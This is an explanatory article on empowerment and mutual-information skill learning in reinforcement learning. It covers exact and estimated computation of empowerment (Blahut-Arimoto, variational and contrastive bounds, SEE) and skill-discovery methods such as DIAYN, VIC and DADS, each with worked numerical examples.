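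Most of this geometry was already in the 2021 paper, which analysed skills from a fixed distribution over starting states. Ji and colleagues apply it separately to each starting state, so an agent can compare radii and move to where the radius is largest. They describe such states as central. Klyubin and colleagues had found only that empowerment tended to rise as average distance to other cells fell, whereas the theorem is exact and allows for randomness. But the theorem's centre is a distribution over states, and every starting state has one, even a state in a dead end. A state is "central" in this sense when its reachable futures spread widely, even if it is not in the middle of the map. The same mutual information appears in Ji and colleagues' bound on adapting to unknown rewards.

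### Time saved by choosing a skill

Ji and colleagues also relate empowerment to the time needed to reach a state. Suppose the robot makes repeated runs from s₀, each ending at a random stopping time, until one ends in a particular state. It can draw a new skill at random for each run or use the same skill every time. Empowerment is the average logarithm of the expected number of runs with random skills divided by the expected number with the same skill. The average is over skills and the states in which they end, and the set of skills is chosen to maximize it.

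In the corridor, a random skill ends on the left square one time in six, so the robot needs six runs on average to end there. If it always goes left, it needs two, a third as many, which is a gain of 1.585 bits. Going left also ends in the middle half the time. Ending there takes 2 runs on average, compared with 1.5 for a random skill, which is a loss of 0.415 bits. Counting the loss as negative, the average of the two is 0.585 bits, the same as the radius.

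This works because the expected number of runs until success is one divided by the chance of success on each run, so the ratio of the two waiting times is the ratio of the probabilities in the formula for mutual information.

The lemma measures time in whole runs from the same starting point, which isn't how an agent normally travels. Ji and colleagues give a variant in which the agent draws a new skill wherever it stopped and continues from there. In this variant, the information the first skill carries about later states equals the average reduction in "temporal distance". This measure of travel time still works in continuous spaces, where the chance of hitting any exact point is usually zero.

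The lemma is titled "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", but the evidence that bottlenecks such as doorways score highest comes from calculated examples. The equation can't show this by itself, because it holds at every state. It is still reasonable to expect a large saving at a doorway, because a robot there that keeps switching between left and right takes much longer to reach either room.

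### A key and a doorway

In an empty 5 × 5 grid, the climbing policy goes to the centre square and stays there. Ji and colleagues then added walls and a key that the agent needs to enter some parts of the grid. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, the key is at the top, and the centre square is halfway between them. The trained agent goes to the top, picks up the key and only then settles in the centre, although it gets no explicit reward for picking up the key. Its state includes whether it is holding the key, so being in the centre with the key is a different state from being there without it, and the agent can reach more distinguishable futures when it has the key.

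The other experiment used 8 × 8 grids in which a wall separates two rooms, with a narrow opening between them. Without the wall, the centre of the grid scores highest. An opening in the middle of the wall scores high at discount factors of both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. When the opening is in a corner, the centres of the two rooms score highest at γ = 0.5, but the opening scores highest at γ = 0.95.

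At γ = 0.5, three-quarters of runs end within one move, so for a robot in the corner, a second room adds little empowerment and the surrounding walls reduce it. At γ = 0.95, the average run lasts 19 moves, long enough for access to both rooms to matter more. The discount factor can therefore determine which place the agent prefers, as the horizon could in the older definition.

The grids had at most 64 squares, and Ji and colleagues knew exactly how each one worked, but they still couldn't check every vertex. A 5 × 5 grid with five actions could have as many as 5²⁵ vertices, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. They found a sample by solving for the best occupancy under 500 or 1,000 random rewards from each starting state, so their scores are lower bounds on the true empowerment.

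*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern of climbing and descending in larger simulations, including a legged robot in an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables of the robot and ball, the first policy walked to the centre of the arena and the skills spread out from there. When it covered only the ball's position, the first policy went to the ball and the skills kicked it in different directions. The scores came from learned estimates, so this doesn't test the radius theorem directly, but it shows how much the preferred position depends on which parts of the state the designer includes.

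## How is empowerment computed or estimated?

Computing empowerment exactly requires knowing the probability that each action leads to each result, then finding the distribution over actions that maximizes the mutual information between actions and results. This is feasible on a small grid with known rules. In larger environments, the probabilities are usually unknown and there are too many action sequences to list, so researchers use estimates, many of which are lower bounds.

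### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Suppose an agent has three actions. One always leads to x, one always leads to y, and the third leads to either at random. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit, which it achieves by ignoring the random action and choosing each of the other two half the time.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this answer by repeated adjustment. It starts with equal probabilities and works out the average distribution of results. It then measures how far each action's own results diverge from that average, and raises the probability of the actions that diverge most:

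$$p_{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;p(a)\,2^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,p(s')\right)}$$

When the three actions are equally probable, x and y are equally likely. The outcome distribution of each reliable action diverges from this average by 1 bit, and that of the random action by 0 bits. The mutual information is the average divergence, 0.667 bits. The update doubles the weights of the reliable actions and leaves the random action's weight unchanged, so after rescaling the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the information is 0.8 bits. Another update gives probabilities of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and 0.889 bits. With further updates, the information approaches 1 bit as the random action's probability shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

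The proof that empowerment is a radius also gives a stopping rule for the algorithm. Capacity always lies between the average and the largest divergence of the actions from their average, so the algorithm can stop once these two values are close enough. In this example, they start at 0.667 and 1 bit.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that in a world without randomness, a single update from equal probabilities is enough. The update gives each action sequence a probability proportional to one divided by the number of sequences that end in the same state. On the open grid, five of the 25 two-step sequences return to the start, so each of them gets a probability of 1/65. The only sequence that ends two squares up gets 1/13, and all 13 reachable cells become equally likely.

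The amount of computation grows as N^K × S², for N actions, K steps and S states. With five actions, five steps and 400 cells, that is 3,125 × 160,000, or 500 million. Adding a box that could be in any cell multiplies the number of states by about 400 and the amount of computation by about 160,000. If the agent instead sees a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels, and every possible image counts as a state, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ states, or more than 10¹²⁰.

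### An experiment with exact values

Exact methods are still useful for experiments in small worlds, because estimation errors can't distort the results. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, used them to study whether a policy trained to seek empowerment is a good starting point for learning to reach goals. On a grid with five actions, they counted reachable states when there was no randomness and ran Blahut-Arimoto when the agent sometimes veered to one side.

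On their grid, 32-step empowerment was nearly the same everywhere, and the best fixed horizon depended on the environment. They therefore added up the empowerment at every horizon, giving less weight to longer ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^{k}\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s),\qquad \lambda=0.95$$

This version of empowerment takes a separate maximum for each horizon, so the best behaviour at three steps need not be part of the best behaviour at ten. The occupancy version instead optimises a single set of skills, scored at a random stopping time.

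After this pre-training, they fine-tuned the policies on every possible goal, which took 835 runs with each of their simpler learning algorithms. With REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts a policy directly from its returns, the pre-trained agents needed clearly less data than agents that started from scratch. Starting from the probing policy, which achieves the capacity at each state, also helped, but less. With PPO, a more advanced method, pre-training made no clear difference. DQN, which learns the value of each action, learned faster and ended up somewhat better with pre-training.

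Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training stabilizes noisy learning, which PPO already does by other means. This is plausible, but the algorithms were also trained on different tasks. PPO and DQN learned from images with randomly drawn goals, while the REINFORCE agents received an encoding of their position and trained on one goal at a time. The researchers leave larger environments, where exact values are infeasible to compute, to future work.

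### Counting sampled results

If the rules are too complicated to list but a simulator is available, the agent can simulate action sequences and count the distinct states in which they end. Salge and colleagues scored their block-building agents this way. In a world without randomness, the logarithm of this count is a lower bound on empowerment.

The bound underestimates empowerment when random sampling misses rare outcomes. Of the 3,125 five-step sequences on the open grid, only one ends five squares straight up, so 500 random sequences miss that cell 85% of the time. Because the estimate is the logarithm of the number of cells found, missing all four of the furthest cells would lower it only from 5.93 to 5.83 bits.

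Counting fails in noisy worlds because it treats chance results as control. It would make the screen of random pictures look highly controllable. Counting also fails in continuous worlds, where nearly every action sequence produces a separate result, as with the pole in a noiseless simulation.

Mohamed and Rezende describe a sampling method that allows for noise. It draws a set of action sequences, simulates several results for each, and applies the Blahut-Arimoto update to the sampled sequences. This requires a model that gives the probability of each result. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences, and an accurate estimate typically requires many of them. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of that number, so with 1,000 sequences it is at most 9.97 bits.

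### Small pushes and Gaussian noise

When a continuous system's equations of motion are known, empowerment can be calculated using derivatives instead of estimated from samples. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) assume that the agent's actions are weak, so that doubling an action doubles its effect on later states. They calculate these effects by applying the chain rule along the path the system would follow if the agent did not act. With Gaussian noise added, the link from actions to later states becomes a linear Gaussian channel, whose capacity can be computed with known methods.

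Such a channel splits into independent directions in which the agent can push the state. Each direction has a gain ρ, which is large if a small push there stands out clearly from the noise. The agent has a total power P to divide among the directions:

$$C=\max_{\sigma_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i\sigma_i=P}\;\frac12\sum_i\log_2\!\left(1+\rho_i\sigma_i\right)$$

The best way to divide power between directions follows a rule called water-filling. Suppose two directions have gains ρ of 4 and 1, and a tank has a floor at height 1/ρ under each, so at 0.25 and 1. One unit of water, representing the total power, fills the tank to a level of 1.125, which is 0.875 deep over the first direction and 0.125 deep over the second. Dividing the power in those amounts gives 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 for an equal split. With 0.75 units or less, the agent should put all the power into the stronger direction.

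With this calculation, Tiomkin and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum without a task reward.

The assumption of weak actions fails where contact matters. If a robot stands a metre from a ball, slightly changing its next few movements doesn't move the ball, so its calculated control over the ball is zero, even though the robot could walk over and kick it. LatentGCE, an earlier method by Zhao and colleagues, does not need known equations because it learns a representation in which the channel is linear and Gaussian. Ji and colleagues point out in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that LatentGCE needs examples of many different action sequences in places where empowerment is high, and that these become harder to collect as the number of dimensions grows.

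### A lower bound from predicting the action

Another approach avoids modelling how the world responds. It starts from the version of mutual information that asks how well an observer could identify the action from its result:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(a\mid s,s')-\log_2\omega(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here ω is the distribution from which the agent draws its actions, called the source. The other term, p(a|s,s′), is the true probability that the action was a, given the states before and after. It depends on the unknown dynamics. We can replace it with a model q(a|s,s′), trained on past transitions. Adding and subtracting log q gives

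$$I(A;S'\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')-\log_2\omega(a\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,s')\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s,s')\big)\Big]$$

The last term is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The first term is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the divergence is the gap between the two. Mohamed and Rezende took this variational lower bound from earlier work by Barber and Agakov. An agent can estimate the bound by acting and averaging, without knowing the transition probabilities.

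In the slippery corridor, an observer who sees the robot on the left should be 90% sure that it chose left. A model q that assigns this probability gives the correct value of 0.531 bits. A model that assigns 99% gives only 0.323 bits, because it is penalized heavily for the one case in ten where it is wrong. A model that always assigns 50% gives zero.

Belikov explains why predicting the action is usually easier than predicting the next state. On a grid, only one move leads from a given square to a particular neighbour, but up to four squares can come next. A model that predicts the next state with a single bell curve would centre it between the possibilities, on a state that may never occur.

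*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) computes a reward from two networks that predict the next observation. One network receives only the current observation, and the other also receives the action. The reward is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the prediction loss. Connecting this reward to empowerment requires assuming, among other things, that both networks' losses are about equally far from their ideal values. Over ten runs in a three-room grid, agents with this reward took an average of 0.67 million steps to succeed, compared with 6.7 million for agents with only the task reward and 0.33 million for agents with a novelty-like reward. In a task with a key and a locked door, the empowerment-inspired reward gave no significant improvement.

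A variational estimate may be low because the agent has little control in that state, because the source distribution is not optimal, or because q is poorly trained there.

### Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm

The bound holds for any source ω, but empowerment needs the best one. Mohamed and Rezende improve q and ω in turn, using neural networks that take images as input:

1. The agent carries out sequences of K actions and records the images before and after each sequence. A network compresses the images into states s and s′.

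2. Training adjusts the decoder, q(a|s,s′), to give a high probability to the sequence the agent really used. The decoder predicts the actions one at a time, each based on the one before, so it never has to list all N^K sequences.

3. For a fixed decoder, the best source gives more probability to sequences that the decoder can recognise from their results:

$$\omega^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\ln q(a\mid s,s')]\big),\qquad \mathcal{E}(s)=\frac1\beta\ln Z(s)$$

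4. Z(s) is a sum over all sequences, which would be too expensive. So the algorithm trains a second distribution h and a single number ψ(s) such that ln h(a|s) + ψ(s) is as close as possible to β ln q(a|s,s′). The probabilities in h have to add up to 1, so ψ(s) must account for ln Z(s). Dividing ψ(s) by β then gives an estimate of empowerment in nats.

5. When it acts, the agent looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest expected estimate.

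The constant β limits how spread out the source can become, because the optimisation can otherwise diverge when actions are continuous. With β = 1 and a perfect decoder, updating q and ω in turn is the same as Blahut-Arimoto. In the example with three actions, given x, the decoder assigns probability 2/3 to the reliable action and 1/3 to the random one. The source formula then gives weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which normalise to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as before.

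The computation needed for one decoder update and one source update grows only linearly with the number of actions and the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende compared the estimates with exact values in rooms with at most 400 states, using 20 × 20 images and a horizon of five. The estimates and the exact values were highest in the same place. In an environment with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. This suggests that the estimates captured the differences between locations better than the absolute values, and an agent that only has to choose between locations needs only the differences.

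They then used the method where exact calculation was impractical. One agent built a wall to hold back flowing lava, and another fled from a predator in a simple physics simulation. There were no exact values to compare the estimates with, so the evidence for the method is that the agents behaved sensibly.

### Contrastive estimation and its ceiling

The decoder has to give a probability to every possible action sequence or skill. A contrastive estimator has an easier task, which is to pick the right skill from a list. The most common version, InfoNCE, takes a starting state, a later state, and B skills, of which only one produced that transition. A network gives each skill a score f, and the loss is small if the true skill scores much higher than the others:

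$$\hat I=\log_2 B-L,\qquad L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log_2\frac{e^{f(s_i,s_{+,i},z_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{f(s_i,s_{+,i},z_j)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct skill. If the network can't distinguish the skills, it assigns each a probability of 1/B, so the loss is log₂ B and the estimate is zero. If it always assigns the correct skill a probability of 1, the loss is zero and the estimate is log₂ B. The loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ B even if the skills carry more information.

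*Scaling Empowered Agents* compares each skill with 1,023 others when calculating rewards during training, so no reward can exceed log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Measuring 20 bits would require comparing about a million skills. The limit is harmless if the true values are well below it. But if one state offers 12 bits of control and another offers 15, both estimates are at most 10 bits, and the agent may not learn to prefer either state.

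### Estimates without a simulator

Both the variational bound and InfoNCE need examples of where the skills in a given set end. Empowerment is a maximum over all sets of skills, so even a small change to the policy requires new examples. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, explain that this is why their earlier method, Skillset Empowerment, needs a simulator. The earlier method may have to evaluate thousands of slightly different policies before each update, and running them all in the real environment isn't practical.

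Their new method replaces most of these trials with a model that predicts a short code for the final state instead of the full observation. One network maps an action sequence to a code, and another maps the real final state to a code. The score is the information between skills and predicted codes, minus a penalty for disagreement between the two networks:

$$J=I(Z;Z_n)-\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_n\mid a)\,\|\,p(z_n\mid s_n)\big)\Big]$$

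The penalty is meant to stop the agent from separately counting different actions that have the same result. Suppose two equally likely skills reach the same corner by different routes. If the first network gives the routes different codes, the information is 1 bit. The second network receives only the corner as input, so it can at best give each code a probability of one half. The divergence is also 1 bit, which makes the score zero. If the skills reached different corners, the two networks' outputs could match exactly, and the score would be 1 bit.

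The agent can generate most of the data it needs from the code model, and take most of the remaining real transitions from stored experience. Levy and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the same set of skills maximises both this score and the original mutual information. In their experiments, including some with high-dimensional and very random observations, the method learned sets of skills about as large as those learned by Skillset Empowerment, which had access to a simulator. The method measures the skills available from a state, but Levy and colleagues did not train an agent to seek out the states with the most skills.

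The choice of network also affects the estimate. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* analyses a model that predicts the skill from separate representations of the starting state and the later state. Under the paper's assumptions, the starting state's representation records only what the agent can do next, and the later state's representation records only how the agent could have got there. Suppose a door is randomly open or locked when the agent arrives. The two cases can share a representation as later states, because the same behaviour leads to both, but not as starting states, because an open door gives the agent more options. In the paper's experiments, forcing the starting-state and later-state representations to be the same reduced the mutual information between skills and results.

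However, a more flexible network isn't always better in practice. *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses the same network to represent both states, and its score depends on the difference between the two representations. When Ji and colleagues replaced this with a more general score, training became less stable and the behaviour got worse. The more general network could overfit the collected data and distinguish skills by details that hardly mattered.

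### Can any method maximise potential empowerment at scale?

In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no earlier work had maximised potential empowerment scalably in high-dimensional, continuous settings. This describes the earlier methods fairly. Mohamed and Rezende's agent sought states with high empowerment, but mostly in small grids, and Levy and colleagues worked on measuring empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, which Ji's group published the same month, is the first strong candidate for a method that scales. Its agents reach sensible states in much larger environments, but nobody has verified how close their scores are to true potential empowerment.

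Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE) trains two policies together, one that seeks empowerment and one that carries out skills. In the continuous tasks, each episode begins with 100 steps of the first policy. The agent then draws a random skill and follows it for 300 steps. A contrastive classifier learns to identify the skill from the states it reaches, and the classifier's score is the reward for the skills. To estimate the empowerment of a state, SEE averages the predicted value of eight random skills from that state. This estimate, which in theory is a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment, is the reward for the first policy.

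Starting the skills where the first policy stops matters because the agent then practises them in the places it has to evaluate. When the researchers trained the two policies separately, the skills were still good from the original starting state, but the first policy no longer reliably reached the centre of the arena or the objects.

Besides the legged robot and the ball, the researchers tested a gripper with three cubes. The first policy moved the gripper close to the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions. The researchers also ran LatentGCE and Mohamed and Rezende's method. Both barely moved the legged robot, and neither kept the gripper close to the cubes. LatentGCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where there should be less control over it. Some of the difference may come from the implementation, because the researchers had to write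 much of the code for both methods. There was no public code for Mohamed and Rezende's method, and only part of the code for LatentGCE was public.

They also used SEE in Crafter, a survival game like *Minecraft* with 17 actions and an observation of 1,345 numbers. They defined empowerment over only the player's inventory. Without any task reward, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier result they cite for intrinsic exploration. They describe the amount of training as the same, but their Crafter version also copies game states and tries new skills from them, which adds 0.9 simulated steps for every step they count. This requires a simulator whose states can be copied, the kind of requirement Levy and colleagues wanted to avoid.

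Several practical changes weaken the link between SEE's scores and potential empowerment. In the continuous tasks, the classifier usually trains on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path, instead of always including the skill's starting state. When the starting state was always included, the legged robot's classifier learned to recognise tiny movements, which gave high scores without useful behaviour. The method also relabels old experience with skills that fit it better, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into one another.

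In Crafter, a better estimate of empowerment doesn't always go with better play. The lower bound on empowerment requires a correction term in the skill reward, but this term discourages exploration, so SEE leaves it out at first and phases it in during training. When the researchers left the term out for all of training, the agent unlocked more than 9 achievements, the most of any version, but its scores were no longer estimates of a lower bound on empowerment.

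## How does an agent learn distinct skills without a reward?

SEE's score for a state depends on how well the agent has learned its skills there. Many researchers train skills for their own sake, without asking which states offer the most control. Their training signal is the mutual information between the latent variable z and the resulting behaviour, so these methods are called mutual information skill learning (MISL).

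### From action sequences to skills

Mohamed and Rezende's agent chose a whole sequence of actions before it moved. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced the sequence with an option, a skill that includes a rule for when to stop. An option selects each action based on the current state, so it can correct for a move that goes wrong. Two options count as different only if they end in different states, which greatly reduces the number worth learning. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences, but on a 10 × 10 grid they can end on at most 100 squares.

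For a starting state s₀ and a final state S_f, the objective is

$$I(Z;S_f\mid s_0)=H(Z\mid s_0)-H(Z\mid s_0,S_f)$$

The score is high when the agent uses many options and an observer can identify each one from only where the agent started and stopped.

The agent draws an option z from a distribution p(z|s₀), follows it until it ends, and receives the reward log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀). The learned model q predicts the option from the starting state s₀ and the final state s_f. The reward comes from the same variational lower bound that Mohamed and Rezende used for action sequences. In a grid where random pushes disturbed its movements, the agent learned 30 options that ended in different small areas.

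Salge and colleagues hypothesized that feedback would rarely make much difference to empowerment. Gregor and colleagues compared agents that could react to what happened as they acted with agents that could not. In a 25 × 25 grid with four rooms and random pushes, the agents that could react reached the equivalent of 45.9 distinguishable states in 25 steps, while the others reached 4.7. On an open 10 × 10 grid with 20 steps, the figures were 15.1 and 4.1. These estimates depend on how well the agents were trained, but training quality is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The hypothesis looks wrong for environments where small disturbances add up.

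The algorithm worked with simple linear models and a small number of options, but it failed with neural networks until the researchers held the reward fixed while the policy learned, and the policy fixed while the reward model learned. Their second algorithm drops explicit options and instead infers each action from the final observation. On a 6 × 6 grid with three pushable blocks, it reached about 1,200 distinguishable outcomes. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this version's reward is biased in stochastic environments, so it can settle on a suboptimal set of behaviours.

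### The DIAYN objective

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, extended the idea to simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, judges every state the agent visits instead of only the last one, which gives the agent far more frequent feedback. It maximises

$$\mathcal F=I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S)-I(A;Z\mid S)$$

I(S;Z) is high when the active skill can be inferred from the state. Subtracting I(A;Z|S) discourages skills that differ only in their actions. For example, a robot arm can grip a cup harder without moving it, but an outside observer would see no difference. H(A|S) measures how random the actions are in a given state when all the skills are pooled.

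The formula becomes simpler when we expand both information terms. I(S;Z) equals H(Z) − H(Z|S), and I(A;Z|S) equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z). The two copies of H(A|S) cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal F=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z)$$

In DIAYN, the agent should use many skills equally often, visit states that identify the skill, and act as randomly as it can within each skill. The last requirement makes DIAYN a maximum-entropy method, which means it rewards a policy for acting randomly as well as for its return.

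The objective includes an entropy term, which rewards random actions, because skills can maximise mutual information without covering many states. Suppose two skills share a large grid with four moves. If each skill stays in its own corner, the state always identifies the skill, so the mutual information is already at its maximum of 0.69 nats. To stay there, a skill can choose randomly only between the two moves that run into walls, which gives 0.69 nats of action entropy. If one skill instead wanders over the top half of the grid and the other over the bottom half, the state still identifies the skill, but each skill can now choose freely among all four moves, for 1.39 nats, except along the border between the two halves. The entropy term therefore favours skills that spread out.

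Eysenbach and colleagues show that such an even split is close to optimal on an N × N grid, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The loss occurs at the border, where a random move could carry one skill into the other's half. Shorter borders therefore score higher under DIAYN's objective, so in a building with two rooms, training would tend to place the border at the doorway.

The weight on the entropy term needs tuning. When the researchers trained skills for a point moving in a box, a small weight produced skills that moved the point far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. With a larger weight, the skills covered more of the box, and with a still larger one, they became hard to distinguish. For the simulated robots, the researchers used a weight of 0.1.

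### The training loop

Calculating the true p(z|s) would require adding up over all states and skills, so DIAYN trains a discriminator, q(z|s), to guess which skill is running from the current state. As with the action decoder, imperfect guesses can only lower the estimate of mutual information. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw z from a uniform distribution p(z), and keep it for the whole episode.

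2. Act with the policy π(a|s,z).

3. For each state visited, give the policy the reward

$$r=\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)$$

4. Update the policy to increase this reward plus the weighted action entropy. DIAYN does this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm.

5. Update the discriminator to assign a higher probability to the skill that was really running.

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.25, it is doing no better than chance, and the reward is ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. At a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln 3.6, or 1.28 nats. The reward can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so most of the gain comes well before the discriminator is certain. If the agent visits states typical of another skill and the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is −0.92 nats.

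At the start of training, the skills differ only by chance. If one drifts slightly to the left, the discriminator can learn to associate the left with that skill, and the policy then gets more reward for going further left under that skill. The policy and the discriminator both do better when the skills are easier to distinguish, so training avoids some of the instability of methods that train two networks against each other.

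Rewarding individual states doesn't force skills to be different everywhere. In one experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. All the skills went through the hallway together, even though they earned little there, because they could separate in the room and earn more later.

The term −ln p(z) is constant when the prior is uniform, but it affects whether a longer episode raises or lowers the agent's return. Without it, a confidence of 0.9 would give a reward of −0.105 per step, or about −105 over 1,000 steps. A robot whose episode ends when it falls would then get a higher return by falling at once. With the term, the same confidence gives 1.28 per step, so the robot increases its return by staying upright. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the term can be dropped for tasks where finishing early is desirable.

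### Why the skill prior stays fixed

In theory, fixing a uniform p(z) can rule out the best distribution over skills. The best skills from the left end of the three-square corridor had unequal probabilities, which Variational Intrinsic Control allows the agent to learn. But learning these probabilities causes trouble during training, because differences between skills partly reflect how much practice each has had.

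For a given discriminator, the best prior follows the same rule as Mohamed and Rezende's source distribution, so it favours the skills that are easiest to recognise. If the discriminator recognises one of four skills with a confidence of 0.9 and the other three with 0.25 each, the updated prior would use the first about 55% of the time and each of the others about 15%. The first skill then gets most of the practice and improves further, while the others rarely get a chance to become distinct. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the idea that the rich get richer.

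"Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN) measures the effective number of skills as the exponential of the entropy of the prior over skills. With 50 skills, learning the prior reduced this number by about a factor of ten, whereas a fixed uniform prior keeps it at 50. The comparison used DIAYN with a learned prior as a stand-in for Variational Intrinsic Control, but Gregor and colleagues, who introduced that method, had used a uniform prior in their 30-option grid experiment. The result is therefore evidence against learning the prior early in training, but weaker evidence against Variational Intrinsic Control as a whole.

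*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) attributes the instability to a noisy reward, because the learned prior and the model that predicts the option don't represent empowerment properly until both have converged. It also criticizes fixed priors because they can't adapt to which skills suit which states. In DIAYN, a separate controller chooses the skills and is trained after a task is given.

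### Predicting the skill or predicting the state

DIAYN uses the reverse form of mutual information, which measures uncertainty about the skill. The forward form measures uncertainty about the state:

$$I(S;Z)=\underbrace{H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)}_{\text{reverse}}=\underbrace{H(S)-H(S\mid Z)}_{\text{forward}}$$

The two forms always give the same value, as they did for the robot in the bottom-left corner, and neither rewards a skill just for wandering widely. If four skills each visit all the squares in their own quarter of a 16-square grid equally often, the forward form gives 4 − 2 = 2 bits. If each skill instead stays on one square in its quarter, it gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

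The forms require different estimates. With a fixed prior, H(Z) is known exactly, so the reverse form needs only a classifier. With 50 skills, this is a 50-way classification however complicated the state is. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps this form but uses several discriminators, each for a separate part of the robot's observation.

The forward form needs a distribution over states, which is much harder to model when a state contains a hundred numbers. But it gives designers a separate term for how widely the agent travels. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) follows earlier contrastive methods in using this term to encourage exploration explicitly.

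Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, chose the forward form for another reason, which is that its model can be used for planning. Their method, DADS, considers one step at a time:

$$I(S';Z\mid S)=H(S'\mid S)-H(S'\mid S,Z)$$

A network q(s′|s,z) learns to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward compares its prediction for the skill in use with the average prediction for L skills drawn from the prior:

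$$r=\ln\frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(s'\mid s,z_i)}$$

Suppose the robot moves up from the centre of a grid. The model gives this move a probability of 0.9 under the current skill and 1/30 under each of the three others. The average over the four skills is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.25) = ln 3.6, or 1.28 nats. A discriminator that assigns the current skill a probability of 0.9 would give the same reward. If all four skills moved up with a probability of 0.9, the robot would be just as predictable, but the reward would be zero.

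DADS rewards recognisable movements rather than the recognisable states that DIAYN rewards, so walking north can count as one skill wherever the robot is. DADS also discourages flips, because their landings are hard to predict.

The DADS reward isn't a strict lower bound. Errors in predicting the next state for a given skill lower the estimate, but errors in the average prediction raise it. The average also treats every skill as equally likely in the current state, although some skills may rarely reach that state. Sharma and colleagues consider this reasonable for walking, where any skill should work from any place. Drawing a new skill z at every step would make the approximation more accurate, but when they tried it, the agent learned no useful skills.

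### What the first DIAYN skills could do

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on three standard simulated bodies: a flat two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant with 111 observation variables. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, do flips and fall over. With some skills, the hopper stood or hopped for a whole episode and scored at least 1,000 on the usual task reward, which training had never used. Algorithms trained directly on that reward typically reached 1,000 to 3,000.

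The ant did less well. DIAYN taught it easily distinguishable ways to walk in curves, but no skill made it run straight ahead, which is what the benchmark rewards. No skill scored more than 1,000 on the task reward, which is about what an untrained ant gets for doing nothing, because the reward includes a bonus for survival.

The simplest way to reuse skills is fine-tuning. The researchers tried every skill on the task, took the one with the highest reward, and continued training its networks on the task reward. On all three bodies, these networks learned faster than randomly initialized ones, averaged over five runs. The comparison leaves out the pre-training steps. That is fair if simulation is easy to run and only the reward is hard to obtain, or if many tasks share the same skills, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning needs less total experience for a single task.

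### Choosing and planning over skills

A second policy, called a controller, can learn to choose among skills instead of adapting just one. In DIAYN's ant task, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order at the corners of a 4-metre square, earning one point at each. The controller picked a new skill every 100 steps, so a 1,000-step episode needed only ten decisions. In another task, the half-cheetah had to jump over hurdles, and the controller chose a skill every ten steps. The controller with DIAYN skills outperformed three methods that learned without skills, including SAC and an exploration method called VIME.

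The best result on the ant task came from giving the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass as input. This builds in the assumption that position matters, which is a sizeable hint for a navigation task. It helps when a designer knows roughly what the tasks will involve, but it makes the training less unsupervised.

Klissarov and colleagues point out that fewer decisions also make it easier to work out which one led to success. *Diversity is All You Need* argues for learning the skills before the controller, because if both learn together on a task, the controller stops choosing weak skills, which then receive no signal to improve. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) does train them together, in an agent called Wayfarer. The agent learns skills from the experience its choices in the game produce, and the choices available to it change as it learns.

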